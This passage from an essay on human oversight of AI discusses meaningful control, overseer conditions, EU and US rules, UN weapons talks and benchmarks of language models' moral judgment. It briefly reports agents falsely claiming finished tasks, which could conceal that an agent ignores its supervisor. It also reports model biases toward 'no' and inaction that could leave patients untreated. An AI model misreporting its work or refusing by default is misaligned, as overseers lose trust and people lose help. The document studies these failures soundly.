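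Elish's cases show that this happens, but not how often, because she chose a few well-known accidents. Operators do sometimes make serious mistakes of their own. To tell whether the doctor did, an investigator would have to ask whether a competent person in her position, with the same screen and workload, would have stopped the dose.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons began using the phrase "meaningful human control" around 2013 because they saw that putting a person next to a button wasn't enough. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in 2018, with two conditions that Baum and colleagues adopt:

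- **Tracking:** the machine's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that if their reasons were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the machine understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

These conditions don't depend on whether the human is in the loop. A patient-controlled morphine pump can meet both with nobody watching it. It stops at a certain dose because a clinician set that limit out of worry about the patient's breathing, and it would stop at a different dose if she had set a different limit. The clinician also knows how the pump works. A doctor who approves every request without reading it is in the loop, but the robot's behaviour doesn't track her reasons, because she would have approved any dose.

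A machine can also track some of a person's reasons and miss others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, from distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake, merge and give way correctly while ignoring its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A robot nurse that responds to every request for pain relief might still ignore the patient's wish to be awake when her daughter visits.

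The conditions don't specify whose reasons count. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a machine should track the reasons people ought to act on, not just the ones that motivate them. Otherwise, a robot that served a cruel nurse's wishes would be under meaningful control. But some good reasons apply to everyone. If a robot responds to the fact that pain is bad, that doesn't identify anyone in particular as responsible for the robot.

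Baum and colleagues try to solve this by tying reasons to roles. A rule about confidentiality may rest on reasons that everyone shares, but it binds the head of a research group because she belongs to a university that has the rule. The approach works fairly well when one person supervises a machine on her own behalf. In the hospital, the patient doesn't supervise the robot, yet her reasons matter at least as much as the doctor's, and the robot can't track both when they call for different doses.

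### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what the person doing the checking needs. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and give four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | How the doctor could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the machine does, or its effects | The robot releases the drug before her refusal arrives |
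| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Her phone doesn't show the patient's breathing |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She is too tired to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | She wants to clear the queue and go home |

How much power an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the software's recommendation and report problems to its maker. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections in a workplace where nobody acts on them. They also count boredom as a failure of self-control. If a job is so dull that a normal person can't stay focused, telling the overseer to pay attention won't make the oversight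 effective.

They argue that the first three conditions in the table are enough for moral responsibility, and summarise their view in a formula:

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

If this is right, a hospital doctor who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to stop a robot from giving a bad dose isn't an effective overseer, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the mistake. The formula therefore gives her a defence against becoming a crumple zone.

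However, the formula is slightly too simple. A doctor who skipped the training on the robot may not know enough to oversee it, but she can still be responsible for her ignorance, like the nurse who never reads labels. Meeting the four conditions also doesn't guarantee good results. As the worked example for the off-switch game showed, a doctor with real power and good intentions can do more harm than good by checking a robot that is rarely wrong.

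Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which avoids the second problem. They also allow for more than one overseer. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, a system designer looks for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to have the software retrained. A hospital with a robot nurse could use all three checks, so that patients wouldn't depend entirely on a tired doctor. But when more people share the work, each can more easily assume that somebody else is watching, and Gaube and colleagues say organisations must assign each task explicitly.

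### Setting the rules in advance

Software agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions, make checking even harder. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the head of a research group doesn't have time to approve everything her secretary agent does. Even unlimited time wouldn't solve the problem, because some harms only appear across many actions.

Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week. Each refusal is reasonable because the slot is full or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. The head of the group cares about her students and would object to this pattern, though she might have approved every refusal individually. The agent might also forward a confidential, unpublished manuscript to six correspondents, each time for a sensible reason, and end up circulating it widely.

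This is why she writes her instructions beforehand. Baum and colleagues call them a normative agenda and divide them into four kinds:

- the purposes of the work, and which come first when they conflict
- what the agent may and may not do, including which data and contacts it may use
- the values and commitments that should guide it when no rule settles the matter
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask her

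The last kind brings back human approval for selected cases. For example, the agent might have to ask when it is uncertain, when a request is unlike anything it has handled, or when its refusals start to fall mainly on one group of people. Hadfield-Menell and others studied a similar kind of deferral mathematically, but here the head of the group decides in advance when the agent has to ask, so the agent doesn't have to calculate whether asking is worthwhile.

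She can't list every case, and Baum and colleagues don't expect her to. Many of her instructions will be defaults with exceptions. The agent may normally turn down requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. When she reads the records at the end of the week, she may discover commitments she never thought to write down, such as the one to her students. She then adds them to the agenda.

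For this to work, she must be able to express reasons and exceptions as well as rigid rules. The records must be short and clear enough for a person to read, yet detailed enough to reveal patterns. Her changes must take effect quickly, without the developer retraining the whole system.

Baum and colleagues identify four ways the arrangement can fail and use them to work out who should answer. The examples in the table apply their categories to the students who were turned away.

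| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The head of the group never wrote that supervising students is important | The head of the group |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software turned it into a crude rule about messages containing the word "student" | The provider |
| Compliance | The software stored her instruction correctly, but the agent ignored it | The provider |
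| Inspection | Nobody noticed the pattern in the records | The head of the group if she didn't read them, or the provider if they were unreadable |

This is more useful than asking whether a human was in the loop, because it connects each failure to someone who could have prevented it. But it may be hard to tell which failure occurred. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers tried to make working agents fail, recorded eleven kinds of failure. In one, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. The head of the group could read such an agent's reports every evening without discovering that it was ignoring her.

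### Answering without being at fault

Sometimes harm occurs even though nothing in the table has gone wrong. Suppose the head of the group wrote a good agenda and read the records carefully, but the agent exposed a colleague's confidential draft through an exchange unlike any it had handled. Matthias would find a responsibility gap here, since the head neither controlled nor foresaw what happened.

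Baum and colleagues argue that she still owes her colleague an answer. They rely on Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability, which is "strict" in the legal sense that it doesn't require fault. Someone is answerable if others can legitimately demand reasons from them, whether or not they deserve blame. She might justify what she did by showing that her instructions were right. If they weren't, she might offer an excuse, which admits that something was wrong but denies that she deserves blame. For example, she might say that she couldn't reasonably have known about the problem. If she has neither a justification nor an excuse, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise, and blame may then be appropriate.

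The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of answerability because he thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to a harm they couldn't foresee. Kiener replies that there is also an earlier opportunity. The head of the group couldn't have foreseen this leak, but she could take precautions against leaks in general, and taking them was already a response to the reasons for protecting confidential work.

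The software's provider may also be answerable for the leak. Baum et al. argue that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so each can owe the colleague a full answer. They therefore expect machines to produce an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and think the remaining problem is deciding whom to ask first.

This fills the gap only in part. The colleague is guaranteed an explanation, but not compensation or an admission of wrongdoing, and Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is a separate question. Strict answerability also risks creating new crumple zones. A university could name a junior employee as the agent's supervisor, tell her that she must answer for everything it does, and then blame her when the first scandal comes, even though having to answer for something isn't the same as being to blame for it.

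Kiener's argument suggests a defence for the doctor with the approval button, since her answerability depends on having had a real chance to take precautions, and she had very little chance. She didn't choose the robot or write its rules, and she can't change them. The hospital committee could do all of this, so it has more to answer for than she does. But Baum and colleagues restrict their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it can cover an institution or a group who share the supervision, which is the usual arrangement in a hospital.

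They also consider several objections:

- Written agendas and inspection records may give an illusion of control. They reply that their requirements make empty paperwork easier to recognise, but admit that this doesn't prevent it.
- Luck still matters, because an agenda may happen to cover the cases that arise or happen to miss them. They answer that the supervisor owes an explanation either way, and that bad luck may excuse her.
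- Writing, reading and revising all this takes time. They accept that an overworked supervisor without good tools will fail, and that her employer has to give her the hours.
- People harmed by an agent may lack the standing or the money to challenge its supervisor. Baum and colleagues think institutions have to provide both.

Baum and colleagues conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent needs these conditions and current systems can't meet them, companies should wait before using such agents. But their argument is philosophical, and they leave it to future research to find out how well people write agendas and how soon they stop reading the records.

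### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the risks, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

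These duties match much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. The power to override and stop the system is causal power, and understanding the system is epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control, though a doctor who knows she tends to trust a machine too much may still do so. No law can guarantee good intentions. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and doesn't generally require human approval before each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

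Baum and colleagues think agendas written in advance could satisfy Article 14 for software agents. But a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties, and it isn't clear whether writing a detailed agenda counts as such a modification. If it does, the law would discourage hospitals from writing the careful instructions that make oversight work.

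The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and would probably cover the robot nurse. As of November 2026, hospitals and manufacturers therefore don't yet have to comply with Article 14.

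Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions that other laws authorise, and people who give explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view, and contest the decision.

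The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities have said that this person's review can't be a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An employee's signature on the loan refusal therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

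Unlike Article 14, which gives powers to the overseer, Article 22 gives a right to the person the decision affects. In Baum and colleagues' terms, this right gives her standing to demand an answer. But it usually helps only after the decision has been made, which is acceptable for a loan but not for a dose that stops a patient's breathing.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop,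 or even on the loop. It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use in the field.

This is closer to setting rules in advance than to approving each action. It could satisfy the tracing condition if the commander understands the weapon and the area well. But "appropriate" is vague, and the directive lets the required judgment vary with the weapon and the situation. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for the department to update its definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

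*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a US presidential memorandum in June 2026 told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered an update to defence policy. The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April, without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report from Bloomberg, the doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and future ones in which AI will initiate actions while humans monitor them. It also suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy.

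The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That doesn't contradict the doctrine's passage on autonomy, because the official was describing present practice and the passage is about the future. If the change it describes happens, people would move from approving actions to monitoring them, a job that Fitts and colleagues thought people did badly.

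### The UN weapons talks

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take precautions to protect them. States have spent more than a decade discussing whether to add rules specific to these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

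A group of government experts finished a text in September 2026 that could form the basis of an agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But after Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, the final version leaves out ethical considerations, as well as predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those last four would have helped provide the knowledge that responsibility requires, because a commander who can't predict a weapon, or find out afterwards why it fired, can't easily answer for what it did.

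The treaty's member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Because some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", the states agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

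The meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue work for two more years but no commitment to binding rules. The experts will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), so a binding treaty is still possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) were much less impressed, and one called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

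States that want a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, where one country's objection wouldn't stop them. The Red Cross pointed out that in October 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty without the main military powers would leave out many of the countries most likely to build these weapons, but it might still make using them less acceptable.

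### Requiring evidence that oversight works

Laws and policies often require human oversight without first establishing that people can provide it. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made by software alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others, such as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, emphasise human discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

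Green argued that these policies have two flaws. The available evidence suggested that people often can't do the checking the policies expect of them. The policies may also make matters worse by reassuring the public, since an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, then blame that human when something goes wrong.

Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification, and the agency couldn't go ahead without democratic approval. He called this institutional oversight, because it holds the institution responsible for the arrangement instead of relying on the employee at the end of the process.

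Before introducing the approval rule for the robot nurse, the hospital could run a trial. It could give doctors a realistic number of simulated requests during a night shift, including some for dangerous doses, and count how many dangerous doses they stop and how many good ones they block. It could then use these counts in the formula for when checking is worthwhile to see whether the doctors' approval helps patients. If it doesn't, the hospital could redesign the check or decide not to use the robot.

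Green's proposal has drawbacks. A small welfare office may not be able to afford a proper trial, and doctors who know they are in a trial may be more careful than usual. An agency could also use the burden of proof as an excuse to keep a human process that makes even more mistakes, so it should measure that process too.

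## Tests of machine moral judgment

To meet Green's standard for the robot nurse, a hospital would need to know how well its software judges moral questions. Recent tests give very different impressions. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 89 out of 100 for the alternatives it proposed to dilemmas that seemed to offer only two options, while people averaged 74. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Most of the resulting rankings changed when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

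Tests of machine moral judgment measure different things. Some researchers check whether a machine's verdicts match people's, and some ask people to rate its reasoning against a human's. Others reword a question to see whether the machine's answer changes, or score the reasoning itself.

### Agreement with human verdicts

The simplest test is to give a machine situations that people have already judged and count how often its judgments match theirs. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an early system built to make such judgments. Delphi is a language model trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, had written these judgments for earlier datasets.

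*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that a system trained this way can at best imitate the people who supplied the judgments. Imitation could still help a robot predict what most people find rude. But most people in a society can be wrong about a moral question, as many were about slavery, and a machine that imitated them would be wrong too.

It also matters whose moral judgments the machine matches. The science journalist Dolan (2026) reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of other societies. A robot with an excellent agreement score could therefore misjudge what patients at a hospital in Jakarta care about.

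*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with people in more detail, using dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit someone. It covers nine preferences, such as saving more people, saving people over pets, and saving those who obey the law. For each preference, the researchers calculate how much a feature changes the chance that the model saves a character, averaged over all the other features. The comparison shows where a model differs from people, but not whether it should. For example, people in the original survey tended to save high-status characters over low-status ones, a preference few hospitals would want a robot to share.

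A robot may also achieve a high rate of agreement with very little judgment. Suppose doctors would refuse 90 of 100 requests for extra morphine. A robot that refused every request would agree with them 90 percent of the time, but it would deny the drug to all ten patients who should have had it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing tests may not adequately measure the moral reasoning that models need in practice.

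Even a model's verdict can be hard to determine. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* used two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, pulling a lever diverts it onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. The researchers put each dilemma to two OpenAI models 1,000 times.

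| Model | Pull the lever: yes | Pull the lever: no | Push the man: yes | Push the man: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 0% | 89.0% |
| o1-mini | 99.2% | 0% | 40.1% | 19.4% |

The remaining answers were evasions or refusals. GPT-4o often contradicted itself about the lever, so a researcher who asked only once could have reported either answer. The two models also differed greatly, though the same company made both.

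Researchers also have to decide how to handle refusals. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when a model responded that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose one of the options anyway. This makes comparison with people easier, but it produces answers that an ordinary user might never see.

### Blind comparisons with human reasoning

Some researchers avoid defining a right answer by asking people which reasoning they find better. Their studies build on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's.

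In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, without telling them that GPT-4 had written some. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, the participants thought GPT-4's reasoning was better on almost every measure, including intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked which explanations a computer had written, participants identified them more often than chance would predict, possibly because the computer's explanations were better.

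The comparison was fairly easy for GPT-4, since there were only ten pairs of explanations and undergraduates wrote the human ones. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to writing style.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

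This is good evidence that a language model can write moral advice that people like at least as much as an expert's, but weaker evidence that the advice is better. Appiah writes partly to interest newspaper readers, while GPT-4o was only answering the question, so some raters may have preferred plainer writing. The raters also couldn't find out what happened to anyone who took the advice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings skeptically because the column's questions are so difficult.

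Such results also go out of date quickly. *A moral Turing test*, which appeared in August 2026, tested two versions of GPT-3.5, a model that was already several generations old.

### The same question in different words

Moral advice shouldn't change just because someone rephrases the question. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested whether language models meet this standard in four studies published in 2025. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives a simplified version of one of their situations, in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The question then comes in two versions.

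| Wording | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" | Help | Stay on the call |
| "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" | Stay on the call | Help |

Someone who thinks you should help will answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second. Language models tended to answer "no" to both, so their advice depended on how the user phrased the question. Across such situations, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points towards one word or the other, while the four models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

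The models also had a strong bias toward inaction. They made the altruistic choice about half the time when it required doing something, but 99.25 percent of the time when it only required carrying on as before, such as keeping a job you hate because it helps others. People made the altruistic choice about half the time in either case. A robot nurse with the models' bias might leave a patient in pain because giving morphine requires action.

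Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the researchers looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. These strong biases appeared in the version trained to be a good chatbot, but not in the one that had only learned from large amounts of text or the one trained further on data from psychology experiments. Developers often do chatbot training by having people rate a model's answers, and a rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice that the model would have said the opposite if asked differently.

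The four models in these studies came out in 2024, and newer ones have the problem in more complicated forms. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for a total of 1.35 million trials. He separated a model's view from its bias by combining its answers to two opposite wordings. Suppose a model chooses to help the roommate 30 percent of the time when helping means answering "yes", and 90 percent when it means answering "no". Then

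Lean towards helping = 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2

Bias towards "yes" = 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6

Both numbers run from −1 to 1. This model leans slightly towards helping, but the word "no" has a much larger effect on its answers.

Huang independently varied three parts of a "no" answer: the word itself, its position in the list of options, and the rejection of what the question proposed. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first, it had a total bias of −0.91, meaning it said "no" to almost everything. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21.

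OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed nearly unbiased when it answered "yes" or "no", with a score of −0.08. But when Huang replaced those words with the letters A and B, he found a bias of 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed. The model tended to agree both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it.

Every version Huang tested had at least one such bias. The biases were all small in Claude Opus 5 when it reasoned as long as it could, but newer models weren't consistently better than older ones. He had more success when he changed the test so that models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified them. The results then mostly matched the views he had measured with rating scales. A hospital should therefore probably let a model explain its recommendation freely rather than make it choose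 from a list of options.

Other small changes to a prompt also affect models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" affected answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views don't hold up. According to Zhu and Lazar, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) showed that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

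### Whether a model ranks wrongs at all

Wasson and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether moral comparisons are transitive. Someone who weighs one wrong against another should be able to rank them, which requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

In one example, a model chooses among three military targets that differ only in their side effects. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking of the three harms can explain its choices, even if its justification for each choice sounds good.

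The researchers compared seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness, using short descriptions at six levels of severity. They presented every pair in both orders, so each of the five models made 12 sets of choices. They recorded the probability the model gave to each possible first word of its answer instead of asking each question many times.

A single ranking fitted the choices at least loosely in 36 of the 60 sets, meaning that the model favoured the worse wrong in each pair at least half the time. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard of 90 percent, and 6 of those came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers also allowed for a model that switches between several sensible rankings, as a person who sees merit in different moral views might, but this fitted only 13 sets.

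Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way it failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. One version of xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but second from the bottom when the order was reversed.

When the researchers averaged all 12 sets, the problem largely disappeared. Four of the five models now seemed to have nearly the same sensible ranking, similar to most people's, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for three of these models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set.

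Suppose a model picks physical harm as worse than disloyalty 90 percent of the time when harm comes first, but only 20 percent of the time when harm comes second. The model mostly picks whichever option comes first, but the average across the two orders is 55 percent, which looks like a slight tendency to pick harm. Many studies of machine morality average answers like this, so some of the agreement they report between machines and people may come from the averaging.

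Wasson and colleagues made the models answer before reasoning, which probably makes them look worse than they would in a hospital. They note that order affects people's moral choices too. Still, their result is a problem for anyone who wants a model to give quick verdicts without explanation.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tests a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote criteria for a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, the model gives advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, the model has to decide for itself. In one of these, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the rules on reporting.

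Each dilemma has about 23 criteria, weighted from 3, for a point that a good analysis must include, to −3, for a serious mistake. Another language model checks which criteria an analysis meets. The score is the share of the total weight that the analysis earns by making good points and avoiding mistakes.

For the morphine case, the criteria might include considering the risk to the patient's breathing (3), asking what she would want (2), and recommending that the robot hide the dose from the doctor (−3). An analysis that discussed breathing, forgot to ask what the patient wanted, and didn't recommend hiding anything would score

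(3 + 3) / (3 + 2 + 3) = 75 percent

The criteria don't favour a particular conclusion. When two groups of experts wrote careful arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas, the two sets of arguments didn't score significantly differently.

The developers first scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. The averages varied widely between parts of the task.

| What the criteria cover | Share satisfied |
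|---|---|
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% |

The models did best at avoiding harmful advice, but a model can do that by recommending almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 often discussed both sides and suggested a compromise without saying what to do. The models' average score was lowest for weighing considerations. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor may think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments, which is partly a failure to predict an outcome. Scores on mathematics and programming tests didn't predict which models would do well.

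Some of the models may have scored low because the test's developers could not see all of the models' reasoning. Companies such as Google and OpenAI usually show only a summary of it, whereas the developers of open models publish the full text. The highest scores went to open models.

Zhu and Lazar think flaws in the test also lowered the models' scores. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 published criteria against this instruction, and it flagged 44 percent as too specific or demanding. Some criteria combined two points, so an answer that made only one got no credit. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the flagged criteria and another model reviewed them, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

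The scores of all 13 models went up by similar amounts, so GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have rewritten the criteria in its own favour. But it may have made the test too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 on the new version, almost as high as the far larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. The rewritten test probably doesn't separate good analyses from adequate ones, though small models may be that good at moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the test can't measure whether a recommendation follows from the analysis before it. Nobody has had people write such analyses under the same conditions, so it is unclear what a good human score would be.

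RIET Lab had similar results with a smaller test of whether models can apply a moral principle to a case. Twelve leading models did poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of this was due to how the test framed the task and the answer format it required. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) found that the models tested had persistent trouble with abductive moral reasoning, which means working back from the facts to whatever best explains them.

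### Performance and competence

In 2026, Julia Haas and other researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed better tests in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter (2026), they think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across many cases. A hospital can test a model in only a few thousand situations, so it needs some reason to expect good decisions in situations it hasn't tested.

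Moral judgment is hard to test partly because models are trained on most of the internet, including the famous dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them. A model could repeat the standard answer to the trolley problem without being able to work out the answer to a similar problem. GPT-4o's training data may even include some of the columns it was compared with. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests to use unfamiliar cases, and suggest one in which artificial insemination creates a very unusual family relationship.

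They also want researchers to vary the details of each case systematically. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model's verdict should change when that detail is added. It should not change when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday, because the day is morally irrelevant. This test is stricter than one for consistency alone, which a robot could pass by always refusing morphine.

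The same method can help check a model's explanations, which may be persuasive but have nothing to do with how it reached its verdict. If the robot nurse says it is withholding a dose because the patient's breathing is slow, the hospital can give it the same case with normal breathing. If it still withholds the dose, slow breathing probably wasn't the reason.

Some evidence suggests that models' stated reasons are less stable than their verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models' answers with and without prior reasoning. The verdict changed in 1 percent of cases for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. In all five, the moral theory the model cited changed more often than the verdict. If a model reaches the same verdict but cites a different theory, it may have added the theory afterwards,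 as people also do.

Values vary between cultures, so better tests won't settle which ones a machine should have. Haas and colleagues suggest that countries may need to work together on tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some people would reserve the term "moral competence" for beings that can take responsibility and care about others. By that definition, today's language models don't have moral competence, regardless of their test scores.

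### What written dilemmas leave out

Almost all these tests use written cases, in which a person has already noticed what matters and written it down. A robot nurse would have to notice for itself that the patient is frightened, or that she has stopped answering. Kilov and colleagues criticise tests that highlight the moral features of a case in this way. They also think tests should check whether a model recognises that it needs more information.

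When asked for ordinary advice, models judge a quarrel as the user presents it and can't investigate what the user left out, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) point out in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Their study used 2,939 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

Video tests are closer to a robot's situation than written dilemmas are. Zhu and Lazar mention EgoNormia, a 2025 test that shows models scenes filmed from a person's point of view and checks whether the models understand which norms apply. The best models that could process video did far worse than people. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but high scores on written dilemmas aren't evidence that they have.

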